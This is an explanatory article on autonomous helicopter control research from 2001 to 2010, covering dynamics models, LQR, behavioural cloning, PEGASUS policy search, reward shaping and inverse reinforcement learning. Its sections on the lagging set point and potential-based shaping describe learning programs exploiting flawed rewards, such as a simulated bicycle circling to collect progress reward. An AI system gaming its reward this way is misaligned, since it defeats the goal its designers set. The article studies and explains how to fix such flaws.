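# What autonomous helicopter projects showed about learning from demonstrations, specifying rewards and preventing crashes

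## Helicopter control and three ways to use an expert's demonstration

An autonomous helicopter is flown by a computer instead of a human pilot. Between 2001 and 2010, research groups at Carnegie Mellon University, the University of California, Berkeley, and Stanford University got small unmanned helicopters to hover, fly upside down and eventually perform whole aerobatic routines. Their main tool was reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning in which a program searches for behaviour that earns a high numerical score. They also relied on demonstrations, which are recordings of an expert pilot's stick inputs and the helicopter's motion during a flight.

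The projects ran into problems that come up whenever people train a machine instead of programming it. They have to convey what the expert is trying to do, specify a reward that scores the machine's behavior, and keep it from crashing while it learns. All three are harder with helicopters than with most vehicles because of how helicopters fly.

### Four controls and an unstable hover

A pilot steers a helicopter with four controls. The collective changes the angle of all the main rotor's blades at once, which changes the thrust. Two cyclic controls vary the blade angle during each revolution, which tips the helicopter forwards or backwards, or left or right, and makes it accelerate in that direction. The tail rotor control turns the nose by changing the thrust of the small sideways-facing rotor at the back. On the Stanford helicopters described in Abbeel, Coates and Ng's *Autonomous Helicopter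 Aerobatics through Apprenticeship Learning*, the tail input was a desired turning rate, and an onboard hobby gyroscope adjusted the tail rotor to achieve it.

*Autonomous helicopter flight via Reinforcement Learning*, by Ng, Kim and colleagues, uses hovering in place to show why helicopters are awkward to control. Suppose the main rotor turns clockwise, seen from above. Turning it twists the helicopter's body anticlockwise. The tail rotor stops the twist by blowing air to the right, which also pushes the whole helicopter to the left. To stay in place, the helicopter has to lean slightly to the right, so that a little of the main rotor's thrust cancels the push.

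A perfectly level helicopter therefore drifts and does not return on its own. Tilt produces acceleration, so a small error in tilt grows into speed and then into distance. Ignoring drag, one degree of unwanted tilt held for five seconds moves the helicopter about two metres and leaves it travelling at nearly a metre per second. The pilot has to keep correcting, and the corrections interfere with each other. Climbing makes the main rotor work harder, which changes the torque on the body and swings the nose. A large turn with the tail rotor pushes the helicopter sideways. The effect of the collective also varies with speed. Abbeel and colleagues note that the same blade angle gives more lift in forward flight than in a hover.

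### The Markov decision process

Researchers formulate this problem for a learning algorithm as a Markov decision process, the standard mathematical description of a task that requires a sequence of decisions. The state is a list of numbers that describes the helicopter at one instant. Ng and colleagues used twelve: three for position, three for orientation (roll, pitch and yaw), three for velocity and three for rates of rotation. An action is a setting of the four controls. A policy, which engineers call a controller, is a rule that gives an action for each state. Ng and colleagues' policy had to produce an action fifty times a second.

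The formal definition in Abbeel and Ng (2005), in *Exploration and Apprenticeship Learning in Reinforcement Learning*, has six ingredients. Besides the states and the actions, there is a set of transition probabilities (how likely each next state is, given the present state and action), a time limit $H$, a distribution over starting states, and a reward function $r$, which gives every state a numerical score. The value of a policy $\pi$ is the total score that it can expect to collect:

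$$U(\pi) = \mathrm{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{H} r(s_t)\;\middle|\;\pi\right]$$

Solving the problem means finding a policy that makes this number as large as possible, or close to it. "Markov" refers to the assumption that the probability of each possible next state depends only on the current state and action. This is roughly true at best for a helicopter, because the rotor stirs up the surrounding air, which affects the flight, and the twelve numbers don't describe that air.

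Nobody knows a helicopter's transition probabilities in advance, so the researchers estimated them from flight data. The result is a dynamics model, a formula that predicts how the machine will move. The basic Stanford model had one short equation for each axis of motion. For rolling to the left or right, with the terms that the group dropped in practice left out, it reads

$$\dot p = B\,p + C\,u_1 + D + w$$

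where $p$ is the current roll rate, $\dot p$ is the rate at which it changes, $u_1$ is the position of the left-right cyclic control, and $w$ is random noise that stands in for everything the formula omits. The constants $B$, $C$ and $D$ come from the data. Because they enter the equation linearly, ordinary linear regression on a flight log can find them. With a model of this kind a program can try out thousands of flights in simulation, where a crash costs nothing.

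Abbeel and Ng think the transition probabilities are usually the hardest part to specify, while the reward typically follows from the task. Few people who have tried to model a helicopter would dispute that the dynamics are hard to specify. Their view of the reward is truer of hovering than of aerobatics, where choosing a reward became a research problem.

### The quadratic cost and what LQR computes

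For a hover, the reward is easy to sketch. Ng and colleagues subtracted points for the squared distance from the desired position, the squared error in heading and the squared velocity, and subtracted more for large control inputs, to encourage smooth flying. Each term had its own weight. The same recipe works for following a path: at each moment $t$, let $e_t$ be the list of differences between the helicopter's state and the state it should be in, and let $u_t$ be the list of control inputs. The cost, which is just the reward with its sign reversed, is

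$$c_t = e_t^{\top} Q_t\, e_t + u_t^{\top} R_t\, u_t$$

In the simplest case, the matrices $Q_t$ and $R_t$ have nonzero entries only on their diagonals, and these entries are the weights. The formula then squares each error and each input, multiplies each square by its weight, and adds up the results. Because of the squaring, an error of two metres counts four times as much as an error of one metre. The weights determine how different kinds of error compare, such as how many degrees of wrong heading are as bad as a metre of drift.

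The linear quadratic regulator (LQR), a method from control engineering, finds the best policy for a cost of this form if the dynamics are linear, meaning that the next state is a weighted sum of the present state and the inputs, plus noise. It produces a table of gains, which specify how far to move each control per unit of each error at every moment of the flight.

A toy case with a single error and a single input shows where the gains come from. Let the error after one step be $e + u$, and let the cost be $(e+u)^2 + \rho u^2$, where $\rho$ is the weight on using the control. Setting the derivative with respect to $u$ to zero gives

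$$u = -\frac{e}{1+\rho}$$

The controller removes half the error in one step with $\rho = 1$, and a tenth with $\rho = 9$. The lowest achievable cost is $\rho e^2/(1+\rho)$, which is again a constant times the squared error, so the same calculation works for each earlier step. LQR repeats it backwards from the end of the flight, with matrices in place of single numbers.

Real helicopter dynamics are not linear, so Abbeel and colleagues approximated them as linear around a trial flight path, solved the LQR problem, simulated the resulting controller to get a new path, and repeated the process. They knew of no guarantee about how good the final solution would be, though the method worked well for them. More important here, LQR gives the best controller for the model, which may not be the best one for the aircraft. It also takes the weights and the target path as given, so if these describe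 the wrong behaviour, the controller will be optimised for that behaviour.

### Copying the expert's actions

An expert's demonstration can enter this scheme at different points. The most direct use, behavioural cloning, skips nearly all of the scheme. It pairs every recorded state with the action the expert took there and trains a policy to reproduce the pairings. Much of its appeal is that it needs no reward function or dynamics model. People had tried it on vehicles well before the helicopter projects.

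The most often cited precursor is ALVINN, a neural network that steered a converted Chevrolet van at Carnegie Mellon. Pomerleau (1989), in *ALVINN*, trained the first version on 1,200 artificial road images because collecting enough varied pictures of real roads looked impractical. The graphics program that made the images also supplied the correct steering direction for each. No human driver was involved in the training, so this version is a weaker example of learning from demonstrations than ALVINN's reputation suggests. The trained network drove the van along a 400-metre path through a wooded part of the campus at half a metre per second.

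Pomerleau introduced a human driver in the follow-up, *Rapidly Adapting Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation*. He fed a smaller network live camera images while a person drove, and trained it to match the person's steering. After about five minutes of driving at about four miles per hour, the network could steer at up to 20 miles per hour, the van's top speed.

Pomerleau saw that plain copying would fail here because a competent driver stays in the middle of the road, so the recording contains no examples of steering back from the edge. A network that strays a little reaches situations missing from its training data, and its errors can build up. Pomerleau therefore used software to create the missing examples. It shifted and rotated each camera image to make 14 more, as if the van were up to 1.25 metres to one side or pointed up to six degrees off course, and a simple geometric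 rule adjusted the driver's steering to match. Such a simple rule was enough because the van moved slowly on flat ground. For a helicopter halfway through a roll, working out what the pilot would have done from a slightly different state takes something close to a full dynamics model, which copying was supposed to make unnecessary.

Another weakness appeared on a poorly defined dirt test road with a ditch along its right side. The driver had been following the road, but the recording was equally consistent with keeping the ditch in the same place on the right, and the network learned to steer largely by the ditch. When the van drove the same road in the opposite direction, with the ditch on its left, it swerved from side to side.

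The next task was flying a simulated aeroplane. In *Learning to Fly*, Sammut, Hurst and colleagues (1992) logged people piloting it and turned the logs into an autopilot. According to *A Framework for Behavioural Cloning* (Bain and Sammut, 2001), three people each flew the same plan 30 times, from take-off through two turns to a landing, and produced about 90,000 recorded events. A program that learns decision trees then derived if-then rules for the elevator, rollers, thrust and flaps. One pilot's take-off rule was roughly to wait until the aircraft was moving, pull back hard on the stick until the nose was more than four degrees up, and then level the stick.

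The autopilots flew the plan more smoothly than the people had, because the learning program pruned away rules that reflected only occasional slips. But they could fail entirely in situations outside the recorded range. Bain and Sammut attribute this to the lack of any representation of goals, since the rules only connect situations to actions. In the successful flights, the researchers had partly made up for this by dividing the plan into seven stages by hand, training separate rules for each stage, and writing ordinary code to decide when one stage ended and the next began.

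### Learning the dynamics, or learning the goal

A demonstration can instead serve as data about how the helicopter responds to the pilot's actions. The Stanford procedure began with about 20 minutes of flying in which the pilot deliberately made abrupt changes on each stick. These changes show the helicopter's response most clearly, although nobody would want a policy that copied them. The reward still has to come from somewhere else, and Abbeel and Ng assume that it is known.

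The third way to use a demonstration is to infer from it what the pilot was trying to do. Inverse reinforcement learning looks for a reward function under which the expert's behaviour would be good. A related method estimates the trajectory the expert was trying to fly. For example, a pilot who attempts a somersault on the spot will usually drift a few metres. A cloned policy learns the drift along with the somersault, but a method that infers the goal can, in principle, treat the drift as an error and compute control inputs that fly the manoeuvre better than the pilot did. This also requires a dynamics model and some assumption about what counts as an error.

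The Stanford group calls its methods apprenticeship learning, a term that covers more than one of these uses. Abbeel and Ng give "imitation learning" and "learning by watching" as other names for it. The 2009 overview *Apprenticeship Learning for Helicopter Control* lists a dynamics model, target trajectories and reward parameters among the things the group learned from demonstrations. It doesn't list rules for converting the helicopter's state into stick inputs, and the Stanford aerobatic controllers computed their own inputs with LQR. A report that a helicopter "learned by watching" therefore doesn't specify what was learned from the demonstrations.

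### Who flew what, 2001 to 2010

Abbeel and colleagues outline the decade's progress. In 2001, Bagnell and Schneider at Carnegie Mellon achieved a sustained hover with a learned policy that handled only the two cyclic controls. In 2002, Gavrilets and colleagues flew a few aerobatic manoeuvres, including a roll, with controllers they designed from a physics-based model. In 2003, Ng, Kim and their co-authors reported that a 3.6-metre Yamaha helicopter had hovered and flown precise upright manoeuvres under a learned policy. In 2004, Ng and a Stanford team achieved a sustained hover upside down.

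In 2006, the Stanford researchers' autonomous helicopters flew flips, rolls and funnels (fast circles at a steep pitch) along paths the researchers had specified by hand. By 2008 the group was inferring the paths from several demonstrations, and its helicopters flew complete airshows. That year they also landed without engine power to the rotor, an emergency procedure called autorotation. The 2010 article also reports a manoeuvre called "chaos", which many pilots consider the hardest.

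The Academy of Model Aeronautics holds an annual contest for human pilots of radio-controlled helicopters, with manoeuvres in three classes of difficulty. Ng and colleagues used the first three manoeuvres of the hardest class as tasks for their policy. The reinforcement learning competitions, which were unrelated to the Academy's contest, were between computer programs that had to learn to hover a simulated helicopter.

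## Flights with hand-written rewards, 2001 to 2004

The first three projects to fly a learned controller, at Carnegie Mellon, Berkeley and Stanford, used recordings of pilots' flights only to learn how a helicopter moves. Engineers fitted a dynamics model to the recordings, wrote the reward themselves, and had a computer search for a policy that scored well in simulation. They did not try to copy the pilots' flying or infer from it what good flying is. Writing a reward for hovering gave little trouble, because staying in one place is easy to score. Following a path is harder to score, and the Berkeley group had to rework its reward before its helicopter could follow one well.

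### Tuning a hover on many models at once

Bagnell and Schneider (2001), in *Autonomous Helicopter Control using Reinforcement Learning Policy Search Methods*, flew a Yamaha R-50, the type of helicopter that the Berkeley group also used. Their controller for the two cyclic controls had only ten parameters. They kept it small because a helicopter's sensors don't measure everything that affects its motion, and finding the best policy for a partly hidden system is intractable in general. Simple controllers with a sensible structure often do well enough in practice, so an engineer can fix the structure by hand and have a computer search for good parameter values, an approach called policy search.

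The search tests candidate controllers on a model, which will be wrong somewhere. The usual practice at the time was to fit the single most likely model and treat it as correct, which control engineers call certainty equivalence. Bagnell and Schneider instead scored each candidate on a distribution of models and looked for a controller with a high average score.

A toy case shows what the averaging buys. Suppose that one step of flight changes the position error from $e$ to $e + bu$, where $u$ is the control input and $b$ is the strength of the helicopter's response. The controller is $u = -ke$, and the search has to choose the gain $k$. If the best-fitting model has $b = 1$, trusting it gives $k = 1$, which removes the whole error in one step. But suppose the flight data leave a one-in-five chance that $b$ is really 2.5. In that case $k = 1$ turns an error of one metre into 1.5 metres on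 the other side, then 2.25 metres back again, and the swings grow until the helicopter crashes. Minimising the average squared error over the two models gives

$$k = \frac{\mathrm{E}[b]}{\mathrm{E}[b^2]} = \frac{1.3}{2.05} \approx 0.63$$

With this gain, if $b = 1$, as the more likely model has it, 37% of the error remains after a step, so the controller is slower and less precise than it could have been. If $b = 2.5$, it overshoots, but each error is only 59% as large as the one before, so the helicopter stays in the air.

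Domain randomisation, a close relative of this idea, is now used by roboticists to train policies in simulators whose settings vary from run to run. In *Domain Randomization is Sample Efficient for Linear Quadratic Control*, Fujinami, Lee and colleagues (2025) analysed it for the LQR problem with unknown linear dynamics. They compared it with certainty equivalence, which designs a controller for the best-fitting model as if that model were correct. They proved that, with a suitable spread of models, the shortfall from optimal performance eventually shrinks at the same, optimal rate under both methods as data accumulate. A more cautious method, which guards against the worst plausible model, can cope with much less data, but their bound for it is looser once data are plentiful. They conjecture that domain randomisation falls between the two when data are scarce, and their numerical experiments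 agree, but their proof requires at least as much data for domain randomisation as for certainty equivalence. The benefit that Bagnell and Schneider sought, safety with a few minutes of data, is therefore plausible but unproved even for linear systems.

They report that the learned controller was robust and performed well on the real helicopter. The flight shows that a controller tuned this way can fly, but it too leaves open whether one tuned on the single best model would have crashed.

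Bagnell and Schneider also replaced the quadratic cost on position. Squaring means a few large excursions can dominate the total, especially when the score is averaged over models that include some badly behaved ones. The search then favours controllers that rush back from far away, which takes steep tilts, where a model fitted to ordinary flying is least reliable. A calm return makes more sense for a hover. Ng and his co-authors still used a quadratic cost two years later and their helicopter also hovered, so hovering evidently did not require replacing it.

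### PEGASUS: fix the luck, then search

Bagnell and Schneider searched for their parameters with PEGASUS, a method from Berkeley that Ng and colleagues then used on their own helicopter. PEGASUS deals with the problem that a realistic simulator includes random gusts and other noise, so the same policy gets a different score on each run. If the noise shifts each score by ten times the real difference between two policies, a search for higher scores will mostly select policies that had lucky runs.

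Ng and Jordan (2000), in *PEGASUS*, start from the observation that a computer simulation isn't really random. The program calls a random number generator and then computes the next state by a fixed rule. They make the random number an explicit input:

$$s_{t+1} = g(s_t, a_t, p_t)$$

Here $s_t$ is the state, $a_t$ is the action, and $p_t$ is one or more numbers drawn uniformly at random between 0 and 1. For example, if a gust should strike one time in three, $g$ can produce it whenever $p_t$ is at most one third. The method has four steps.

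1. Draw a starting state and a long list of random numbers. Together they make up one scenario. Repeat until there are $m$ scenarios, and keep them.
2. Run a candidate policy through each scenario for a fixed time. Nothing is left to chance, so each scenario yields exactly one flight.
3. Add up the rewards along each flight and average the totals:

$$\hat V(\pi) = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\sum_{t=0}^{H}\gamma^t R\big(s_t^{(i)}\big)$$

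4. Change the policy's parameters, run the new policy through the same scenarios, and keep the change if the average rises.

The discount factor $\gamma$, a number just below 1, makes later rewards count slightly less. Because every policy is tested against the same gusts at the same moments, luck affects comparisons between policies much less, and $\hat V$ becomes a deterministic function that any standard optimiser can maximise. When Ng and colleagues instead drew fresh random numbers for every evaluation, the method failed to learn any reasonable controller for their helicopter.

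A policy could still score highest because it happens to suit the chosen scenarios. Ng and Jordan worked out how many scenarios are enough for $\hat V$ to be close to the true value for all policies under consideration at once. When there are finitely many actions, the number depends on the flexibility of the policy class, the accuracy wanted and the discount factor, but not on the number of states or the complexity of the dynamics. With continuous actions, such as stick positions, a simple policy class is no longer sufficient and the result needs further conditions. In both cases the "true value" is the value in the simulator, so the guarantee doesn't cover differences between the simulator and the helicopter. Averaging over models is meant to address those differences.

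### The Berkeley hover and the licensed pilot

Ng and colleagues built their simulator from 339 seconds of a human pilot's flying and set aside another 140 seconds for testing. Their R-50 helicopter could carry 20 kilograms and cost about $70,000. It measured its motion with accelerometers, gyroscopes, a compass and satellite positioning accurate to about two centimetres.

Less than six minutes of data was enough to fit the model, partly because the group built in what it already knew. It used coordinates attached to the helicopter, so that climbs facing east and north counted as examples of the same motion. It wrote in the effect of gravity instead of estimating it, and set to zero the terms that physics rules out, such as a direct effect of sideways tilt on forward speed. It added three hidden variables to model the delay between a control input and the response. It estimated the rest with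 locally weighted regression, which makes a separate linear fit for each prediction and gives the most weight to recorded moments that resemble the current one. The group compared versions of the model by how well they predicted flight over both the next fiftieth of a second and longer periods.

The policy was a small neural network. The engineers chose its connections by reasoning about which control should respond to which error. The forward-backward cyclic control, for example, depended on the position error, speed and tilt in that direction. The learning algorithm set only the strengths of the connections. The reward used the quadratic cost, with weights that made its terms roughly the same size, plus a very large penalty for reaching states that the flight data didn't cover.

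PEGASUS scored each candidate policy on 30 simulated scenarios of 35 seconds each, a total of 17.5 minutes, which was about three times as long as the pilot had flown to provide the data. The group tried two ways of improving the score, and both worked. One estimated the slope of the score, and the other made random changes and kept the improvements. The resulting policy kept the real helicopter stable on its first flight.

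The group also compared the learned policy with a pilot whom Yamaha had trained and licensed to fly the R-50. In plots of 30 seconds of hovering, the helicopter moved about less under the policy than under the pilot.

A single flight is enough to show that something is possible. The maiden flight showed that a policy trained entirely in a simulator, itself fitted to a few minutes of data, could keep a real R-50 in the air using all four controls. This was open to doubt before 2003, and an earlier attempt on the same helicopter, using a robust control method called μ-synthesis, had worked in simulation but failed on the aircraft.

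A single flight shows almost nothing about reliability. According to *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robot learning, even 20 successes in 20 independent trials are compatible with a true success rate as low as 83.2%, at the usual 95% confidence level. The lower bound for $n$ successes in $n$ trials is $0.025^{1/n}$, which is 29% for three flights and 2.5% for one. Ranking policies takes even more data. Telling a 60% success rate from a 70% one takes about 356 trials of each policy, according to the same survey. Roboticists still rarely run close to that many. *Beyond Binary Success* (Snyder, Badithela and colleagues, 2026) gives 10 to 60 trials as the common range for robot arms, and *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026) repeats a warning that many robotics papers may be measuring statistical noise. The failure of μ-synthesis is therefore weak evidence against the method, and Ng and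 colleagues called the failure inconclusive.

The comparison with the pilot is better than a single pass or fail because it records how far the helicopter strayed at every moment. Snyder and colleagues found that such graded measurements can separate two policies with far fewer trials than pass-or-fail scores can. But the 1,500 readings from a 30-second hover, taken at 50 a second, are not independent trials, because they share the same wind and aircraft and each is nearly identical to the one before. Ng and colleagues knew this, so when they tested the model's predictions on a moment excluded from the fit, they also excluded a 16-second window around it. By that standard, a 30-second hover contains about two separate observations.

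The plots also include only one pilot. A different licensed pilot, or the same one on a calmer day, might have hovered more tightly. The pilot judged the helicopter's position by eye from the ground, while the policy received twelve numbers from precise sensors fifty times a second. This may be the right comparison for deciding whether to use the policy, but it doesn't measure how well the learning algorithm did at the pilot's own task of hovering by eye.

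### The lagging set point

The group next worked on its three manoeuvres from the Academy of Model Aeronautics contest. In the first, the helicopter flies backwards around an upright triangle, with pirouettes (turns on the spot) at two points along the base. Flying backwards is much less stable than flying forwards. In the second, it backs out to the edge of a circle, pauses, and flies round it with its nose always pointing at the centre, which many human pilots find especially hard. The third is a vertical rectangle, with pirouettes in opposite directions halfway along the two vertical sides.

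A hover controller needs very little change to follow a path, because it already takes a desired position, the set point, as an input. Ng and colleagues moved the set point slowly along the path, and the helicopter followed it. They also added connections to the network so that the cyclic controls and the tail rotor could correct for the side effects of large turns and climbs.

The obvious reward is the old one, with the moving set point in place of the fixed one. Ng and colleagues rejected it, because a helicopter that follows a moving point is always behind it. A simplified controller makes the reason plain. Suppose it accelerates the helicopter by $k$ times the distance to the set point and brakes it by $d$ times the speed $v$. At a steady speed the two must cancel, so

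$$k \times \text{distance} = d \times v, \qquad \text{distance} = \frac{d}{k}\,v$$

If $d/k$ is half a second and the set point moves at 2 metres per second, the helicopter settles 1 metre behind it. The reward then penalises a 1-metre error at every step, even if the helicopter is flying exactly along the line at the right speed.

The false error matters because a policy can reduce it by flying more aggressively, so it doesn't lower every policy's score by the same amount. With a weight of one on each squared distance, the accurate flight loses 1 point per step. A more aggressive policy that cuts the lag to 25 centimetres loses about 0.06 for the lag. It could then stray 90 centimetres to one side, losing another 0.81, and still score better, with a total penalty of 0.87. Anyone watching would call it the worse flight. Because the fault is in the score, a better optimiser would only find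 the bad policy more reliably.

The group fixed this by measuring the error from a different point. Ng and colleagues describe an imaginary observer who looks at where the helicopter is and works out which part of the ideal path it is trying to fly through. The cost is the squared distance from that point, which in the simplest case is the projection of the helicopter's position onto the path. Suppose the path runs along the $x$-axis, the set point is at $(10, 0, 0)$ and the helicopter is at $(9, 0.2, 0)$. The original cost is $1^2 + 0.2^2 = 1.04$. The projected point is $(9, 0, 0)$, so the new cost is $0.04$, which is the error the observer would care about. Where a path crosses or returns to itself, two distant parts of it can be equally close to the helicopter, so the program has to keep track of which part comes next.

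The repaired reward no longer penalizes lateness. This is acceptable when the shape of the figure is what matters, but it would not be if the helicopter had to meet a schedule. Even a helicopter that hovers at the start of the path and never leaves has no error.

### Potential-based shaping

So the reward also has to favour progress, but simple ways of rewarding progress go wrong. *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, a set of lecture slides by Klassen (2016), recounts the standard example, a simulated bicycle. In 1998, Randløv and Alstrøm rewarded a learning program for riding towards a goal without penalising it for riding away. The bicycle circled near its starting point, at a radius of 20 to 50 metres, and collected the reward on each lap. In Klassen's simplified version, every step subtracts 1 point, every step in the right direction adds 3, and reaching the goal adds 100.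 One step forward and one step back then give a net gain of 1 point, so a program that repeats them for long enough scores more than it would by reaching the goal.

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, had already found a kind of bonus without this flaw. Give each state $s$ a number $\Phi(s)$, its potential. When the system moves from $s$ to $s'$, add to the reward

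$$F(s, s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

Over a flight of three steps, with later rewards discounted as usual, the bonuses add up to

$$\big[\gamma\Phi(s_1) - \Phi(s_0)\big] + \gamma\big[\gamma\Phi(s_2) - \Phi(s_1)\big] + \gamma^2\big[\gamma\Phi(s_3) - \Phi(s_2)\big] = \gamma^3\Phi(s_3) - \Phi(s_0)$$

The intermediate potentials cancel over any number of steps $T$, leaving a total of $\gamma^T\Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0)$. If the task runs indefinitely and the potentials are bounded, the first term goes to zero, leaving $-\Phi(s_0)$, which depends only on where the flight began. Every policy's score shifts by the same amount, so the ranking of policies doesn't change. Ng, Harada and Russell also proved that any other kind of bonus, except one that only rescales the whole reward, makes a worse policy look optimal in some tasks.

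Ng and colleagues chose a potential that rises along the path. If the potential is the number of metres covered and discounting is negligible, a metre forward earns one point and a metre backward loses one, so flying back and forth earns nothing. With discounting, the gains and losses don't cancel exactly. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that single steps around a loop can still carry a positive bonus, but that the formula prevents looping from raising the total. With $\gamma = 0.99$, moving from metre 10 to metre 11 earns 0.89 points. Moving back loses 1.10, or 1.09 after discounting, so the round trip loses about 0.2.

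A reward based only on the projected error gives a helicopter that stays still on the path the same score as one that flies it perfectly. Where the theorem holds, the bonus never changes the best policy, so it can't fix this. The scheme still works because PEGASUS stops each simulated flight after a fixed time, so the term $\gamma^T\Phi(s_T)$ hasn't faded away, and it is larger the further along the path the helicopter has got. The policy's structure also helps, since the controller still receives a moving set point and would need odd parameters to ignore it. The conference paper doesn't separate these effects. The advantage of the potential over a cruder bonus is that the helicopter gets credit only for where it ends up, and none for covering the same ground repeatedly.

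Keeping the best policy unchanged also doesn't guarantee faster or safer learning. In *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance*, Khabibullaev and Dandekar (2026) trained agents to cross small grid worlds, some with a line of deadly lava in the way. With a bonus that rewarded getting closer to the goal but did not penalize moving away, none of 20 runs learned the task. With a proper potential based on the shortest route around the obstacles, agents learned to cross the lava grid faster than with no bonus. But a potential based on straight-line distance did not clearly speed up learning, and it more than doubled the deaths in lava early in training.

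The deaths happened because the potential in the formula was negative everywhere except where a run ended, and had to be zero there. Halfway across, stepping into the lava therefore earned about 0.5 points at once, compared with about 0.12 for the best step towards the goal. The difference cancels out over a whole run, and the lava is never the best choice, but an agent that has just begun to learn may not know that yet. Ng and colleagues trained their policies in simulation, so bad early policies used computing time but crashed no real helicopters.

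Once the reward no longer depended on the set point, the group was also free to change how the set point moved. A helicopter responds to the collective almost immediately and to the cyclic controls much more slowly. When the set point moved diagonally upwards, as on the sides of the triangle, the helicopter therefore climbed too early and its path bulged outwards. The group delayed the vertical part of the set point's motion by a short time and let the search choose the delay along with the other parameters. The set point now followed a distorted path so that the helicopter would fly the intended one. The original reward would have undermined this correction by penalizing a helicopter on the intended path for its distance from the distorted one.

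With these changes, Ng and colleagues retrained the policy and flew all three manoeuvres "fairly accurately". They published the flight paths next to the Academy's diagrams, along with videos. They gave no contest scores or average errors, and no human pilot flew the same figures for comparison. The flights show that the repaired reward produced recognisable versions of difficult manoeuvres, but not where the policy would have placed in the contest. The group also didn't report a flight with the original reward, so the case against that reward rests on the argument about lag, which is simple enough to check on paper.

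### Hovering upside down

A model helicopter can fly upside down because its collective control can tilt the rotor blades to a negative angle, which reverses the thrust. This is harder at low speeds because, according to the Stanford team's *Inverted Autonomous Helicopter Flight Via Reinforcement Learning*, helicopters are highly unstable at those speeds and controllers for slow aerobatics are particularly difficult to design.

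The team flew its inverted hover in December 2003, using the same method as the Berkeley project. It recorded flight data, this time 391 seconds, fitted a noisy nonlinear model, and used a reinforcement learning algorithm to find a controller in simulation. Development took 72 hours. This is the best evidence from these years that the method saved labour, since the team didn't have to design a controller from scratch for a new and unstable kind of flight. But it doesn't show how long a newcomer would need, because Ng had already spent years on the algorithm and the earlier helicopter.

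Hovering upside down also avoided the difficulties of the contest manoeuvres. The target was fixed, so the reward function didn't need terms to separate lag from error or to encourage progress along a path. A human pilot turned the helicopter upside down and then handed control to the computer, which kept it in place.

Turning a helicopter over is a different problem from keeping it inverted. Halfway through the turn, the helicopter is on its side, so the rotor's thrust points sideways and nothing holds the machine up. A working hover controller never reaches that state, and a few minutes of hovering data contain no examples of it. More recently, in *AcroRL*, Rodriguez, Sayag and colleagues (2026) trained one policy to turn a small four-rotor aircraft upside down and another to turn it back, and used a conventional controller for the flying before and after. In their hardware tests, the typical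 position error stayed below 33 centimetres.

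## Mathematical guarantees for learning from an expert

The first learned controllers used pilots' recordings only as data about the dynamics. Abbeel and Ng then proved two theorems about learning from demonstrations. The 2004 theorem applies to a learner that knows the dynamics and uses demonstrations in place of a reward function. The 2005 theorem applies to a learner that knows the reward and uses demonstrations to learn the dynamics without deliberately risky flying. Neither theorem covers a project that lacks both a good model and a good reward at the start.

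### Matching the expert's feature expectations

Driving well means trading off speed, lane, distance to other cars and much else. Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, admit that they can drive but could not confidently write down the weights. They therefore ask the designer only for a list of features, such as whether the car is in the right-hand lane or has just hit something. Each feature $\phi_i(s)$ is a number between 0 and 1, and they assume that the expert's true reward is a weighted sum of the features:

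$$R^*(s) = w_1\phi_1(s) + \dots + w_k\phi_k(s)$$

The learner knows the features but not the weights, whose absolute values add up to at most 1. Because the reward is a sum of this kind, a policy's value depends on only $k$ numbers, its feature expectations:

$$\mu(\pi) = \mathrm{E}\left[\sum_{t} \gamma^t \phi(s_t)\;\middle|\;\pi\right], \qquad \text{value of } \pi = w \cdot \mu(\pi)$$

Two policies with the same feature expectations have the same value, whatever the weights are. If their feature expectations are merely close, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality limits the difference in value. Writing $\mu_E$ for the expert's feature expectations,

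$$\big|w \cdot \mu(\pi) - w \cdot \mu_E\big| \;\le\; \lVert w \rVert\,\lVert \mu(\pi) - \mu_E \rVert \;\le\; \lVert \mu(\pi) - \mu_E \rVert$$

The last step holds because the weight vector has length at most 1. The learner can calculate the distance on the right without knowing the weights, so it never has to find them. To get the distance down, the algorithm alternates between guessing a reward and computing a policy:

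1. Start with any policy and work out its feature expectations.
2. Find the weights under which the expert beats every policy found so far by the widest margin.
3. If even that margin is small, stop.
4. Otherwise compute the best policy for those weights, add it to the collection and return to step 2.

A simpler version keeps a running blend of the policies found so far and sets its next weights to the expert's feature expectations minus the blend's. For example, a hovering task might have two features, "close to the target" and "gentle on the controls", each measured as a share of the flight, without discounting. The expert scores 0.80 on closeness and 0.60 on gentleness, and the learner starts with a sluggish policy A.

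| Weights tried | New policy | Blend after this step | Distance from expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | A: 0.20, 0.90 | 0.20, 0.90 | 0.67 |
| 0.60, −0.30 | B: 0.90, 0.20 | 0.65, 0.45 | 0.21 |
| 0.15, 0.15 | C: 0.80, 0.65 | 0.776, 0.618 | 0.03 |

The first guess at the reward is absurd because it rewards rough handling, but it is useful because it produces policy B, which errs in the opposite direction from A. After the third policy, the blend scores within 0.03 of the pilot for every permitted set of weights. For example, if the pilot's true weights were 0.7 and 0.3, the pilot would score 0.740 and the blend 0.729, even though the calculation never produced weights close to these.

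To fly the blend, the computer picks one policy at random before each flight, choosing C 84% of the time, B 10% and A 6%. The guarantee therefore applies to the average over flights, and one flight in ten would use B, the rough controller. Abbeel and Ng also offer a more sensible option for a helicopter, in which a person examines the collection and picks an acceptable policy, here C.

The theorem also gives a sufficient number of demonstrations. To be within a fraction $a$ of the largest possible score with probability $1-\delta$, it is enough to have

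$$m \;\ge\; \frac{2k}{a^2}\,\ln\frac{2k}{\delta}$$

This formula does not depend on the number of states or the complexity of the expert's behaviour. A task with a huge state space can therefore need few demonstrations if a short list of features captures what matters. The number the formula gives can be far higher than needed in practice. For 15 features, 10% accuracy and 95% confidence, it gives about 19,000 demonstrations. In their simulated driving tests, also with 15 features, Abbeel and Ng used a single two-minute demonstration for each driving style.

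The researchers demonstrated five driving styles, including one that aimed to hit as many cars as possible. For each style, they ran the algorithm for 30 rounds and chose a policy by inspection, and the chosen policy reproduced the style every time. The learned reward weights matched the styles less closely. One style was to stay in the middle lane and ignore other cars, but the weights behind its chosen policy penalised the right lane nearly twice as heavily as the left and hardly penalised driving off the road. Nothing in the style called for either. In a separate test on a grid of 128 by 128 squares, the method came close to the expert's performance after a few demonstrations, while programs that copied the expert's actions needed far more demonstrations or never came that close. All these tests took place in simulation, and the group tried inverse reinforcement learning on real flights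 only later.

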